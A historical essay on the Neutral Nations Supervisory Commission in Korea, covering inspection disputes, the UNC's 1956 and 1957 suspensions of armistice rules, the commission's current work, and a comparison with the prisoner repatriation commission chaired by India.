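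General Wągrowski, who led the Polish delegation, had reportedly made his career in politics, and Rihner took him for a convinced Communist. General Bureš, his Czechoslovak counterpart, seemed more of a soldier and looked relieved once he had said what he had to say. If Rihner read him correctly, Bureš may have doubted his own speeches, but his doubts did not change his vote. Both delegations became nervous after a Polish interpreter fled in September 1953 and a Czechoslovak lieutenant colonel attempted suicide. Rihner believed that more members would have defected if they had not feared for their families.

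This account comes from one Swiss officer, who saw the two delegations from outside and heard some of it from colleagues. It is good evidence that the delegations coordinated their positions and waited for instructions, but much weaker evidence of what those instructions were or who decided them. They could have come from Warsaw and Prague, from Moscow, or from the northern command in Korea. The files of the Polish and Czechoslovak governments would be a better source on both questions.

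When Rihner left in June 1953, the Swiss foreign ministry gave him no special instructions beyond advice to remember Switzerland's neutrality and not to work too closely with the Swedes. He could not follow this advice for long. Zala and colleagues write that because the northern nominees always coordinated their positions, the Swiss felt they had to support the Swedish position constantly to keep the balance. This was far from the independent membership the Swiss had promised in 1953.

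In May 1954 the Swiss foreign minister, Petitpierre, told his country's delegation to consult Bern on anything beyond routine work. An international conference on Korea was meeting in Geneva, and his ministry was worried about the attention that recent polemical statements by the Swiss and Swedish delegations had attracted there. When the UNC ordered the teams out of the South in June 1956, the Swiss member criticised the UNC in the commission, but the Swedish member, on his government's instructions, did not.

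### The charge of spying

Hull also accused the Polish and Czechoslovak members of using large staffs to collect detailed intelligence on the UNC. The Joint Chiefs repeated the charge in their memorandum without giving an example. James Lee, former adviser to the UNC side of the MAC, later wrote that the two delegations often gathered intelligence in South Korea, which was outside the commission's mandate. Jonsson reports the accusation as American opinion and does not say he confirmed it.

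The size of the delegations made people suspicious. At a port, the Swedes and the Swiss had three or four men each, while the Poles and the Czechoslovaks had eight to twelve each, or more. This was partly because they had brought their own drivers, radio operators and supplies. But Rihner's staff told him that many of the men were not professional soldiers and had come from the secret police or government offices, which he said he could not check.

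The two delegations probably did collect intelligence, since their governments were in the Soviet camp and their inspectors lived beside the main supply ports of an American-led army. But even an inspector's ordinary work was very close to spying. He was supposed to count arriving soldiers and inspect incoming weapons closely, and his reports went to both sides. The harm Hull complained of would therefore have come partly from the inspections themselves, as well as from their abuse.

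The northern side had much less to lose from inspections because there was so little to see at its ports. The danger Ridgway had warned of in 1951 therefore fell mainly on the UNC.

### Did only the North cheat?

On 31 May 1956 General Robert Gard, the UNC's senior officer on the MAC, said that the UNC had "faithfully observed" the armistice and cooperated fully with the inspectors. He said that the northern side had violated the armistice and that the Polish and Czechoslovak members had helped to hide this. He pointed out that the UNC had submitted 1,969 reports on combat material and the northern side 162. These figures may cover about one year or nearly three, because Jonsson counts from the armistice taking effect "in June 1955", but it took effect in July 1953.

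The twelve-to-one ratio is weaker evidence of northern underreporting than it appears, because the UNC supplied its army from overseas and would have had many more shipments to report even if both sides had been honest. The absence of any aircraft from the northern reports is stronger evidence. North Korea did not build its own jets, so if its jet force was growing, the new aircraft must have come from abroad without being reported. The northern side replied in 1954 and 1955 that it had followed the rule and brought in no material from abroad.

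General Paul Mohn, who had succeeded Grafström as head of the Swedish delegation, believed that the northern side was avoiding the inspectors by using points of entry that the commission was not free to inspect. An official named Dean reported this view in a confidential message, which the American ambassador, Briggs, forwarded in May 1954 (*The Ambassador in Korea (Briggs) to the United States Delegation*). Mohn's view carries more weight than the UNC's own charges because he was not a party to the war. But he was not a detached observer, as he had strongly advocated abolishing the commission the month before, and Dean's message does not give the basis for his view.

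Lee wrote of "strong evidence" that North Korea had brought in aircraft and other weapons through places other than the ports of entry. In 1955 the UNC's commander told South Korea's National Security Council that the Soviet Union was sending in new weapons outside the ports. Officials in Washington at the time wanted grounds for dropping the weapons rule, but according to Jonsson, they found it harder to prove the violations than to agree that Poland and Czechoslovakia were hostile countries.

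The northern side probably rearmed in secret. Mohn's view and the missing aircraft both suggest this, and the North's rail links with China would have made it easy. But the commission never established it, and the UNC had military reasons for wanting it to be true.

There is also evidence that the UNC broke the rules. In February 1954 the northern side rejected the UNC's charges and accused the UNC of bringing in reinforcing combat material. That accusation is no better as evidence than the UNC's own charges, but some evidence comes from the UNC's side. In the message that Briggs forwarded, an American official also wrote of the rules in the South that "we are frequently in technical violation". The grammar leaves it unclear whether the remark was Mohn's or Dean's, but the official reported it to his own side in confidence and did not dispute it. He gave no details, so the violations may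 have been minor, such as late paperwork.

The restrictions on inspectors in the South were more serious. Jonsson reports that from April 1954 the UNC's side imposed limits much like those in the North. It stopped showing inspectors original documents and let them check troop rotations only after they applied. Around the new year of 1955, the UNC announced that traffic at three of its five ports would end. At about the same time, the South Korean chief of police encouraged the Polish and Czechoslovak inspectors to leave, saying he could not guarantee their safety. Gard mentioned none of the UNC's restrictions when he claimed full cooperation.

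By 1956 only six fixed teams were left, three on each side. Minister Real headed the Swiss delegation from February to September of that year. In his final report, *Schlussbericht des Chefs der schweizerischen NNSC-Delegation, Minister Real* (Real, 2023), he found that the main difficulty in checking the ports was now the "massive restrictions" in territory under UNC control. The UNC explained them mainly as security measures to prevent incidents with South Koreans. It had also handed over much of the running of the ports to South Korean military and civilian services. In some cases it wanted teams to inspect from a helicopter instead of on the ground. Real accepted that this was lawful in principle but thought it should be exceptional. He concluded that the restrictions as a whole could hardly be reconciled with the wording and purpose of the armistice.

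Real's report is strong evidence because he had no sympathy for the northern side's cause and was reporting to his own government. It shows that the UNC was preventing inspectors from confirming that it was not secretly bringing in extra weapons, the same obstruction it accused the northern side of. It does not show that the UNC was actually bringing in such weapons.

Real found that the Polish and Czechoslovak inspectors in the North insisted on physically checking every shipment the authorities announced, while teams in the South often checked smaller shipments only on paper. He suspected that the Poles and Czechoslovaks wanted to be able to claim that inspection was more effective in the North. He therefore told the Swiss inspectors there to use the paper method too, and the Poles and Czechoslovaks eventually agreed. The commission's rules allowed this, but a neutral member had asked for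 fewer physical inspections in the North to keep the other members from making that claim.

Both sides also sent soldiers with armbands into the demilitarized zone and called them police, breaking a rule that the commission did not supervise. Jonsson cites this as an example of their mutual distrust. He also notes that the United States signed a defence treaty with South Korea in October 1953 and brought in weapons and equipment, which was hard to reconcile with its complaints about northern rearmament.

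### Why the inspectors found so little

Lee and the American scholar Fred Iklé mainly blamed Poland, Czechoslovakia and the northern authorities. Iklé called the commission neither neutral, because Communist countries had half the votes, nor supervisory, because North Korea could easily block access. He wrote that it was "worse than useless" to the Americans because it could not stop the northern build-up but did hold back the American response. The aircraft dispute supports his claim that the commission held back the Americans.

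Loyalty to the northern side explains part of the failure. It is the best explanation of the prisoner-camp inquiry, where the teams had good access and still split, and of the delay before Uiju. But it does not explain the boxes of apples at Sinuiju, which an all-Swedish team would also have found.

The Polish and Czechoslovak members' loyalty to the northern side did not always take the form of obstruction. According to Real, most of the facts the UNC cited against them in 1956 dated from 1953 to the summer of 1955. During his time with the commission, they made almost no use of the restrictions in the South, although these would have been excellent propaganda. He thought they wanted to keep the commission alive at any price. The northern side wanted it to continue, so its nominees may have been just as loyal in 1956 as in 1953, when they had shown their loyalty by making speeches.

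Denied access explains more. It prevented the team at Uiju from dating the fighters, and it meant that inspectors at Manpo could do little more than compare one North Korean statement with another. Full railway records might have revealed unannounced trains. Denied access is also the only one of these explanations that applies to the South after April 1954, where the UNC's side imposed the restrictions and Polish and Czechoslovak votes played no part.

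Even honest members with full access to the ten ports would have missed anything that came in by another route. This was probably the most basic reason the fixed teams found so little. Grafström wrote in 1953 that the commission could not prevent either side from illegally bringing in or taking out weapons, in the North or in the South.

The mobile teams were supposed to deal with this problem, but they depended on Polish or Czechoslovak consent and on the local commander, so the other two explanations matter here too. Four mobile teams went out in 1953, and only one, sent to Uiju, was in the North.

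The commission therefore could not judge the UNC's case when Gard presented it in 1956. Real noted that the commission had no power to rule on the case and probably lacked the evidence to decide whether the UNC's reasons were justified.

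## The end of inspections in 1956 and the commission since

Sweden and Switzerland began asking for an end to the commission less than nine months after its first meeting. On 14 April 1954 their envoys in Washington delivered similar notes. The Swedish government wrote that it had joined expecting a political conference to meet soon and end the commission's task. It had feared from the start that the commission would not work, and now believed that fear was justified. It said Sweden would have to reconsider its membership unless Korea reached a settlement or the commission was dissolved soon. The Swiss government asked both sides to consider ending the commission's activities, perhaps at the conference on Korea that was about to open in Geneva.

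The American officials who received the notes told the envoys that the presence of Swedish and Swiss officers in the North deterred worse violations and a new war, according to the U.S. State Department's *The Acting Secretary of State to the Embassy in Korea* (1954). But two months later, in the memorandum that included General Hull's complaint about aircraft, the Joint Chiefs of Staff ranked three ways of abolishing the commission. They preferred to induce Sweden and Switzerland to withdraw. If that failed, the UNC could revoke the fifteen paragraphs that had set up the commission. They ranked renegotiating those paragraphs at Geneva last because they thought it would only give the Communists a platform and a chance to divide the allies.

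If Sweden and Switzerland had withdrawn, the inspections would have stopped without the UNC having to break the armistice, because the parity rule prevented the Poles and Czechoslovaks from inspecting anything alone. The rule had helped them delay the mission to Uiju, and Washington now hoped to use it to shut down the whole inspection system.

In November 1954 Robert Murphy of the U.S. State Department proposed a milder version of the idea to "the Sixteen", the governments that had sent forces to the UNC. Sweden and Switzerland would tell the MAC that the commission had not operated neutrally, ask for new procedures, and pull their inspectors back to the demilitarized zone in the meantime. The State Department's *The Secretary of State to Certain Diplomatic Offices* (1954) records that the meeting agreed that the United States, Britain and France would sound out the Swiss and Swedish governments.

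The Swedish and Swiss governments both wanted the mission to end, but neither would withdraw from it. Jonsson explains that withdrawing on American terms would have strained their relations with the communist countries, especially China and the Soviet Union. It would also have made them look like agents of the side that had nominated them, which the Swiss had insisted in 1953 they were not.

### Threats in the South and bargaining over ports

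South Korea's government did not regard the commission as neutral. In July 1954 demonstrators tried to enter the commission's camp at Inchon. The police chief issued his warning to the Polish and Czechoslovak inspectors that winter, and in August 1955 American soldiers used tear gas to keep a crowd out of the Inchon compound. The UNC was protecting the inspectors from South Koreans, although it wanted the inspectors gone too.

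In January 1955 Hull proposed that the UNC dissolve the commission and cancel the limits on troops and weapons, by itself if necessary. The Defense Department supported him, but the State Department thought this politically and legally undesirable. The U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Department of the Army to the Commander in Chief* (1955) gives the reasons. The United States had concluded the armistice as an agent of the United Nations, after consulting fifteen other governments. In the State Department's view, it could act against northern violations without the enemy's consent, but it would first have to consult those governments again and get their consent.

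The same telegram reminded Hull that he could already move the teams to the demilitarized zone temporarily if their safety was in danger. A serious enough riot would therefore have given the UNC a lawful reason to move them, which it already wanted to do. The United States instead persuaded the South Korean government to stop the 1955 demonstrations so that the Swedes and Swiss could go on negotiating.

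The negotiations went slowly. In a letter of 3 May 1955, summarised in Dodis (1955), the commission proposed to cut the ports of entry from five to three on each side and to staff the remaining teams with officers from two nations instead of four. The UNC agreed to the cut in August. In October the Swedes and Swiss proposed moving the last six teams to the demilitarized zone. The northern side refused, and in January 1956 it offered to keep one team on each side instead.

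The U.S. State Department expected this refusal to drive Sweden and Switzerland out. Early in 1956 it was "convinced" that they would withdraw entirely if the teams stayed at the ports, according to its *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in Korea*. It also thought that world opinion would accept action by the two countries far more readily than action by the UNC. By May it had learned that they would not leave without the consent of both sides and meant to accept the offer of one team each.

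Murphy explained to the Sixteen on 4 May why the UNC would not accept the proposal. The single southern team could ask to visit the other two ports whenever it needed to, so the UNC would have to either put up with constant demands or send all its supplies through one port, which would be expensive and would make that port an easy target for air attack. He expected the northern side to keep bringing in men and weapons by other routes.

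### The announcement of 31 May

Murphy then told the Sixteen that the United States planned for the UNC to announce that it was suspending the rules on inspection in the South for as long as the northern side broke its own obligations. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation, Department of State, Washington, May 4, 1956* (1956) records some allies' unease. Belgium opposed any unilateral step that seemed to depart from the armistice, and the Dutch minister thought that some control should continue. France wanted one last effort to persuade the Swedes and Swiss to leave, and it wanted the UNC to make clear that the suspension was temporary. The South Korean minister objected that moving the teams to the demilitarized zone did not go far enough, because his government wanted the commission dissolved.

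General Gard made the announcement at a MAC meeting on 31 May and said that the UNC would still observe paragraph 13(d), the rule on weapons. Allied governments gave their parliaments similar assurances. In a written answer printed in Hansard (1956), the British government said that the UNC's member governments considered the rest of the armistice still in force.

The northern side protested and demanded on 4 June that the UNC withdraw its statement. It then accepted a temporary return of the fixed teams to Panmunjom, which the Swedish government had suggested in March. Both sides now accepted that the inspectors would leave the ports, but they disagreed about whether this would happen under an agreement or a UNC order, which would determine who could send the inspectors back.

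Real, the head of the Swiss delegation, tried to turn the order into an agreement. The other members were at first ready simply to comply, but on 5 June all four signed a letter recommending that the MAC agree to a provisional withdrawal, which would leave the commission's legal status unchanged. Secretary of State Dulles would not wait, and told his embassies in the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in Korea* (1956) that the removal would go ahead on 9 June and that the UNC would stand by its conditions for any return. The MAC reached no agreement.

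On the evening of 8 June, Gard informed the commission in a short letter that the suspension would take effect the next day. The members met around midnight and voted unanimously to stop all inspections at daybreak. They sent the order over the only telephone line in the Swiss camp. Real protested that the UNC had fallen below the minimum of international courtesy. By 12 June the teams from both halves of Korea were back at Panmunjom, and the Swiss delegation had shrunk from 96 men to 14.

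Gard's suspension covered only the South, but the commission closed the northern posts as well. The UNC had justified the suspension by citing the North's secret rearmament, but the closures left no foreign inspectors at any northern port. The UNC probably did not consider this much of a loss, since the inspectors had been able to see so little there.

Real noted that the suspension did not improve the UNC's military position, because the UNC still had to follow the weapons rule. He nevertheless thought that the commanders' worry about northern weapons was the underlying reason for the decision. He also cited pressure from President Rhee's government, which the Americans found harder to resist once they had accused the North of systematic violations, and American disappointment with the slow Swedish and Swiss diplomacy.

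### Whether one side could suspend the agreement

The UNC based its legal case on an analogy with contracts. According to a State Department note, its August report to the United Nations called the suspension a "remedial step" by one party to a contract after the other had failed to comply with parts of it. A tenant might similarly argue that he can withhold some rent until the landlord mends the boiler, while accepting that the lease remains in force.

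This argument has considerable merit. Without such a remedy, an honest party would have to keep complying while the other cheated, and the armistice gave a side no lawful response to a breach of the weapons rule. States later wrote a similar principle into the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969, which lets a party to a two-sided treaty suspend it over a material breach. The UNC's response also matched the offence fairly well, since it complained that the North was obstructing inspectors and responded by suspending inspections.

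The northern side could cite paragraphs 61 and 62, which allowed no change to the rules without its consent. The UNC could answer that it had not amended the rules, because the suspended paragraphs would take effect again when the North complied. But the UNC alone would decide when that had happened, and a suspension that one party can prolong indefinitely is hard to distinguish from an amendment. Real correctly predicted within months that the provisional arrangement would become permanent.

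The UNC also had to show that the northern side was in default. The evenly divided MAC could not settle that question, so the UNC decided it itself. The UNC's own record weakened its case, because a party that relies on the other's breach should normally have kept its own side of the bargain, and the UNC's side had been restricting inspectors in the South since April 1954. The northern side could also have used the contract argument to expel the teams from northern ports.

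The UNC therefore had a reasonable but not strong case for a temporary suspension. The Swedish and Swiss inspectors had seen obstruction in the North, and a court might have accepted it as a ground for suspending the inspections, but it would also have had to consider the obstruction in the South. No court had jurisdiction, and the commission did not try to act as one.

The Polish and Czechoslovak members had no doubt that the UNC had acted illegally. Real declined to judge, because the commission had no power to rule and probably lacked the evidence. He also stressed that Switzerland had accepted its mandate from both sides equally.

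The commission did not rule because the Swedes and Swiss, half its members, refused to. They had a sound textual reason, but their refusal also spared the side that had nominated them a formal condemnation. They refused again a year later over the weapons rule, arguing that a neutral body with a mandate from both sides could act only if it was united. Jonsson reports that South Korea's chief of staff thanked the Swedish delegate in July 1957. Colonel Tore Wigforss, a Swedish officer on the commission, thought the second refusal had probably contributed to the warmer feeling.

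The suspension also left the commission unsure of its role. The northern side held that the commission kept some powers of inspection outside the demilitarized zone, while the UNC forbade it any activity in the South. In the summer of 1956 Real proposed asking the MAC to settle the matter, but the Poles and Czechoslovaks opposed him and the Swedes would not support him. In November a South Korean F-51 fighter came down north of the demilitarized zone after northern forces had fired on it. The northern side asked for a team to inspect the wreck, but the Swedish and Swiss members refused.

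### The end of the weapons rule

After June 1956 the commission's remaining work was to compile statistics from both sides' reports on troops and weapons. Paragraph 13(d) still limited what each side could bring in, but nobody could check the reports any more. Real warned that this work would become a farce if the UNC imported new weapons despite this limit. Switzerland would then find it hard to stay with dignity or to leave without giving the northern side a propaganda victory.

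The UNC's commander wanted the rule suspended, but Parsons, the State Department official responsible for Korea, disagreed in November 1956. His *Memorandum From the Director of the Office of Northeast Asian Affairs* called the rule the most important part of the armistice after the ceasefire itself. He argued that if the UNC suspended it, the northern side could legally bring in any weapons it liked without reporting them. He thought this risk made sense only if the North were building up sharply and the UNC needed to reinforce greatly in response, "which is not now the case". He saw "no justification" for suspension at that time and warned that the allies and the world public would almost surely take it as a sign of bad faith.

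The State and Defense Departments had tentatively agreed on a "liberal interpretation" of the rule that would let the UNC replace obsolete weapons with newer ones, so Parsons was not proposing to keep old equipment in Korea. This interpretation would have kept the rule formally in place but abandoned the strict reading of "same type" that the commission had applied to aircraft.

He also mentioned that the UNC had made errors in its records soon after the armistice and had not properly kept up its credits for replacement weapons. Under the piece-for-piece rule, a side earned a credit for a new tank or gun for each one it wrote off, so the UNC might have been unable to show that its new weapons were replacing anything. Earlier in the year, its commander had also opposed reporting the new types of weapons he planned to bring in. Suspending the rule would solve both problems, which gave the UNC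 a motive unrelated to northern violations.

On 21 June 1957 General Litzenberg, now the UNC's senior officer on the MAC, announced that the UNC no longer considered itself bound by the limits in 13(d). He listed alleged northern violations and, according to the State Department's record, said the UNC would return to the rule only once the "relative military balance" was restored and the North had shown by its actions that it was willing to comply. His northern counterpart accused the UNC of trying to turn South Korea into "an American base of atomic warfare".

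The accusation about atomic weapons was well founded. According to Jonsson, Dulles had told a press conference on 14 May that the United States would bring atomic warheads to South Korea, and the historian Kim Bo-Young connects even the 1956 suspension with plans for missiles that could carry them. In January 1958 American forces deployed Honest John missiles and atomic cannon there. A generous reader of 13(d) might accept a new jet as a replacement for an old one, but an atomic missile is much harder to justify as a replacement, since neither side had kept any in Korea in 1953. The liberal interpretation that Parsons favoured probably could not have covered these weapons, so they are the most likely reason the UNC gave up the rule instead of interpreting it more loosely.

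This does not prove the complaint about northern rearmament was a pretext. The UNC had made it since 1953, and it was probably true in substance. But in November Parsons, who had every reason to present the American case well, did not think the North was building up on a scale that called for suspension.

The legal argument was also weaker than it had been in 1956. A party that suspends a contract because of a breach has to resume when the breach ends. Litzenberg's demand for a restored military balance went further, because the North could not have met it even by stopping all imports that day. And the UNC was setting aside a provision it had promised a year earlier to keep.

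In its *Circular Telegram From the Department of State to Certain Diplomatic Missions* (1956), the U.S. State Department told its embassies to confirm to Sweden and Switzerland that the commission would continue to receive reports on personnel and combat equipment. On 29 June 1957, however, the UNC announced that it would stop reporting, permanently for weapons and temporarily for personnel. After some argument among its members, the commission limited its evaluations to troop movements.

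### The northern side dismisses its nominees

Once the commission could no longer hinder rearmament, both sides wanted to keep it. The northern side had always wanted it to stay. The South feared that dissolving it would give the North a propaganda victory, and even President Rhee praised the Swedes and Swiss in a 1959 radio interview. The four delegations remained at Panmunjom on roughly these terms for more than three decades.

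The arrangement broke down when Poland and Czechoslovakia ceased to be communist states. Czechoslovakia split in two at the start of 1993. The UNC recognised the Czech Republic as its successor on the commission, but the northern side did not, and the delegation left on 3 April. In November 1994 North Korea told Poland that its appointment had expired, and the Polish officers had to leave their camp on 4 March 1995. Two months later the Swedes and Swiss lost their free access to the northern part of the conference area.

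North Korea was also dismantling the other armistice arrangements. It had stopped attending full meetings of the MAC in 1991, when the UNC appointed a South Korean general as its senior member. In 1994 North Korea replaced its MAC delegation with an army mission intended to hold direct talks with American officers, and China withdrew its own delegation that December. North Korea has not recognised the Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission since 1995.

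The northern side's dismissal of Poland was as doubtful under the armistice as anything the UNC had done. The armistice defined a neutral nation only by its record in the Korean War, and events in Warsaw after 1989 could not change Poland's. The text also did not let a side dismiss a member it had nominated. The northern side evidently cared less about the definition than about whose side Poland was on, as the UNC had when it rejected the Soviet Union in 1952.

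Poland kept its seat, and its representatives now come to Panmunjom through South Korea to attend meetings and sign documents. Their attendance has some legal value, because the Swedish and Swiss members cannot form a quorum by themselves, but a Polish member and one of them can. The parity rule is still formally met, although Poland, the northern side's one remaining nominee, belongs to NATO, as Sweden has since 2024.

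### What the officers do now

Five Swiss and five Swedish officers are stationed at Panmunjom, according to Swissinfo's *Cassis to visit North Korea as Swiss mission reopens* (2026). Gerber (2026), in *SKV-Newsletter Nr. III/2026*, the bulletin of a Swiss association for people who have served in Korea, describes four tasks. The officers observe the armistice work of the UNC's half of the MAC, observe and support its training, watch military exercises, and observe the rotation of UNC and American troops. Only the last closely resembles the work the commission was created to do. The officers do all four only in the South.

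When the UNC suspects that someone has broken the armistice, it invites the commission to observe its investigation. The Swiss and Swedish officers also accompany inspections of the divisions along the front. They write independent reports and make recommendations, but only the UNC's commander may see the recommendations. This nearly reverses the 1953 arrangement, under which the commission had to send its teams' reports to both sides at once. The officers now work more like outside auditors of the UNC than like inspectors for both sides.

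The commission's officers also teach soldiers posted near the demilitarized zone about the armistice. Gerber writes that many South Korean soldiers have basic gaps in their knowledge and that the officers can reach only about a tenth of the troops in person. The commission has therefore put a 20-to-30-minute course online, which ends with a quiz and a certificate.

The commission is openly close to the UNC. DVIDS's *UNC Commander holds first Ambassador Roundtable of 2026* (2026), from the American military's media service, describes a monthly meeting at which the commission's ambassadors join those of the UNC's member states. South Korea's attitude has changed completely since the 1950s. The Korea Times' *Senior officials of S. Korea, Switzerland discuss N. Korea situation* (2026) reports that in November 2026 a South Korean deputy foreign minister praised Switzerland's seven decades of work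 on the commission.

On 25 November North Korea ordered Switzerland to close its newly reopened diplomatic office in Pyongyang and gave the head of the office 48 hours to leave. The Korea Times' *N. Korea expels Swiss diplomat over sanctions weeks after office reopening* (2026) attributes the order to Swiss sanctions on a North Korean children's camp, which Western governments link to Russia's transfer of Ukrainian children. The dispute did not involve the commission. WPXI's *What to know about North Korean move to shut down Swiss diplomatic office* reports that Kim Jong Un had received a new Swedish ambassador two days before the order, although the European Union, of which Sweden is a member, had sanctioned the same camp in September. North Korea's treatment of the two countries does not seem to reflect a consistent view of neutrality.

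### Does the commission still help to keep the peace?

The *2026 Joint Statement by Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission Member States*, issued by Poland, Sweden and Switzerland in Warsaw in April, claims that the commission plays "a crucial role in maintaining the military armistice". It also credits the commission with building confidence on both sides of the line. This second claim is hard to reconcile with Gerber's account, since the commission's officers do not work in the North and the North does not recognise them.

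Wigforss thought in 1957 that a neutral commission sitting where any new war would begin must restrain an attacker. His successor, Brigadier-General Sven Tilly, reported that northern officers had repeatedly told him in private that the commission was the only obstacle to a new war. But these officers were complimenting a member of the commission, which their side used as a propaganda platform, so their remarks are weak evidence of what would have happened without it. A few Swedes and Swiss were unlikely to deter an attacker who was prepared to fight the American troops in South Korea.

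The events of 1993 to 1995 offer a rough test of the strong claim that Tilly heard. The northern side sent away both its nominees and stopped dealing with the rest of the commission, and no general war followed. This counts against the claim but does not disprove it, because the Swedish and Swiss officers stayed.

Jonsson argues more modestly that dissolving the commission would have amounted to admitting that the armistice does not work, and he takes the commission's survival as a sign that its presence helps to maintain the agreement. The first point is reasonable, particularly as the two Koreas have no peace treaty to fall back on. The second does not follow, because each side had its own reasons for keeping the commission after 1957, mostly to do with propaganda, and these would explain its survival even if it had no effect on the risk of war.

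The commission most plausibly helps by improving the behaviour of the southern side. A soldier who knows the rules is less likely to fire when he should not, and a commander has some reason to keep his guard posts in order if foreign officers visit them regularly. This is useful in a place where a misunderstanding could become a firefight. Gerber says that the commission's work helps to limit provocations and escalation, though he gives no figures for incidents before and after that work expanded. Whatever the effect, it does little to reassure the North, which cannot read the commission's recommendations and chose none of the officers who write them.

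## Korea's prisoner commission and the truce commissions in Indochina

The Neutral Nations Repatriation Commission, which took charge of prisoners who refused to go home, had the supervisory commission's four members plus India, so its votes could not tie. It dealt with the same two commands in the same months, so comparing the two commissions shows fairly well what a tie-breaking fifth member adds. The comparison is imperfect because the prisoner commission also had powers that the supervisory commission lacked. Two later commissions in Vietnam, one with three members and one with four, help to separate the effects of the voting rule from those of other differences.

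### Custody of 23,000 prisoners

The northern side wanted all its captured soldiers back, and the UNC refused to return anyone by force. According to a State Department note, the agreement of 8 June 1953 ended eighteen months of talks over this. The two commands would hand prisoners who refused to go home to the commission. For ninety days, each prisoner's own side could send people to explain his right to return. A political conference would then consider the men who still refused. Any man whose future it had not settled within 120 days of the handover would become a civilian.

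In September 1953 the UNC delivered 22,604 prisoners to the commission and the northern side delivered 359, according to the commission's reports in the United Nations' *The Korean Question* (1954). Indian soldiers guarded them in two camps in the demilitarized zone, under the commission's Indian chairman, Lieutenant-General K. S. Thimayya.

The prisoner commission was much stronger than the Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission, which inspected the ports. It had its own troops and held the prisoners in its custody, while the inspectors at Uiju had needed a base commander's permission to see a flight log. It also had the sole right to interpret its terms of reference, so it could settle disputes over their meaning. India owed its seat to both commands, which made it an independent member.

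India did not have to break a tie in the commission's first rulings. When northern observers came to watch the handover, prisoners in the southern camp became violent, and the UNC argued that the negotiators had never meant to allow observers at that stage. All five members disagreed. Thimayya told the UNC's negotiator that the commission was bound only by the text, whatever he had intended. The commission also rejected a UNC complaint about a leaflet that told prisoners their rights. The Swedish and Swiss members were therefore willing to rule against the side that had nominated them when they thought the text was clear.

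### Ten days of explanations

The two sides disagreed about what the "explanations" were for. General Mark Clark, the UNC's commander, wrote that the prisoners had made their choice many months earlier and that nearly all would keep to it. The northern side said that organised gangs in the camp were terrorising men who wanted to go home. In a letter that all five members approved, Thimayya answered that the commission accepted neither assumption. About 110 prisoners had already asked to return, but none had dared to ask openly in his own compound.

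The southern camp certainly had gangs of prisoners. They had leaders and a system of messages, and they regularly beat men who wanted to leave and murdered several. On 20 September the Czechoslovak member proposed breaking up these organisations and removing the ringleaders. The proposal failed. India sympathised with it, but had only 1,524 riflemen in the camp that day to guard 55 compounds, and it thought the cells were too small to break up by moving people around.

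Explanations should have begun in late September, but the commission wanted better facilities and the UNC did not finish building them until mid-October. On 16 October the northern side asked to see 1,000 Korean prisoners, who refused to leave their compounds. The commander of the Indian troops estimated that forcing them out would cause 300 or 400 casualties and asked for clear instructions.

The Polish and Czechoslovak members said that the terms required the commission to produce the prisoners, by force if necessary. The Swedish and Swiss members said that the terms and the Geneva Convention forbade using force. India agreed with the Polish and Czechoslovak members that force was lawful, so that reading probably had a three-to-two majority. But India would not order an operation likely to kill many prisoners unless all five members authorised it and shared the responsibility. The Polish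 and Czechoslovak members objected that the terms required only a majority. They had a good point about the procedure, but Indian soldiers would have had to do the shooting. The Swiss member had also warned that his government might reconsider taking part.

India could break a tie over the meaning of a paragraph by voting. It also let any other member veto the use of force, although the rules did not provide for such a veto.

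Two days later the northern side again asked for Korean prisoners, although the Chinese prisoners were willing to come out. India, Sweden and Switzerland held that the commission could refuse an unworkable request. When they called a vote on a letter saying so on 19 October, the Polish and Czechoslovak members walked out. The majority never sent the letter, and explanations stopped until the Korean prisoners were persuaded to come out on 31 October. The walkout shows that a minority could still delay the commission's work, at least while the majority wanted all the members to keep taking part.

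The longest interruptions came from a dispute about where to put prisoners after their interviews. The rules required the guards to keep them apart from those not yet interviewed, and the northern side insisted on this. The prisoners' leaders, who did not want their compounds split up, refused to let anyone out on those terms. All three parties contributed to the delays. The UNC had been slow to build facilities, the leaders obstructed, and the northern side turned down chances to go on with other prisoners.

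By 23 December the northern side had held explanations on only ten of its ninety days. The daily figures suggest that about 3,000 men in the southern camp heard an explanation. In all, the commission sent 638 prisoners home, 136 of them after an explanation.

### Two reports on one camp

An Indian official, P. N. Haksar, drafted the commission's interim report. The commission adopted it on 24 December by three votes to none. Sweden and Switzerland abstained and attached their own report.

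The two texts agree on most of the events and often use the same sentences. Both describe strong prisoner organisations, murders, and men who had to apply for repatriation secretly. They differ on who was behind this and what it meant. The majority concluded from letters intercepted by the Indian guards that the organisations had a headquarters in Seoul, under South Korea's provost marshal, and passed messages through an American field hospital. The Swedish and Swiss members wrote only that the letters were further signs of strong organisations. The majority would not certify that even the men who had attended explanations were free from coercion. Sweden and Switzerland later answered that prisoners had always had opportunities to apply, and cited the 638 who went home as evidence.

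Some of the evidence supported each pair. According to the commission's majority, nearly all the men who chose repatriation at an explanation did so as soon as they entered the tent alone. On 31 December, when extra guards entered some Chinese compounds to check names, 131 men took the chance to leave. This is strong evidence that fear was keeping some prisoners in the camp, but not that most of them wanted to go home, since only about one in twenty of those who heard an explanation chose to. Some of the others may still have been afraid, and the commission's majority admitted it could not say how many.

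The Swedish member also objected on principle. He thought the commission could not choose among the facts without blaming one side, and he saw no reason for it to blame anyone. He wanted a short report on the stoppages and their direct causes, in effect fact-finding without adjudication. But if prisoners were refusing to come out because someone in Seoul had told them to, that was also a fact, and omitting it would also have favoured one side.

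The Polish and Czechoslovak members had the opposite objection, that the draft was much too mild about the UNC, but they voted for it because they wanted a report that the commission could adopt. Their vote is the clearest sign that having a fifth member changed how the others behaved. On the supervisory commission, neither pair had much to gain from moderation, because the other pair could still block a decision. On the prisoner commission, a pair could get a majority by accepting wording that India could support, as the Polish and Czechoslovak members did.

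### What India's vote settled

India did not belong to either camp. The majority shifted with its view of each question:

| Date | Question | India agreed with | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1953 | Could the commission refuse the northern side's choice of prisoners? | Sweden and Switzerland | Poland and Czechoslovakia walked out, and the northern side kept asking |
| 24 December 1953 | Should the commission adopt Haksar's report? | Poland and Czechoslovakia | It did, and Sweden and Switzerland wrote their own |
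| 24 December 1953 | Could the commission extend the explanations by itself? | Sweden and Switzerland | The explanations ended |
| 12 January 1954 | Should the prisoners become civilians on 22 January? | Poland and Czechoslovakia | The commission rejected the idea |
| 21 January 1954 | Would releasing them break the terms? | Poland and Czechoslovakia | The commission ruled that it would, and the UNC released them |

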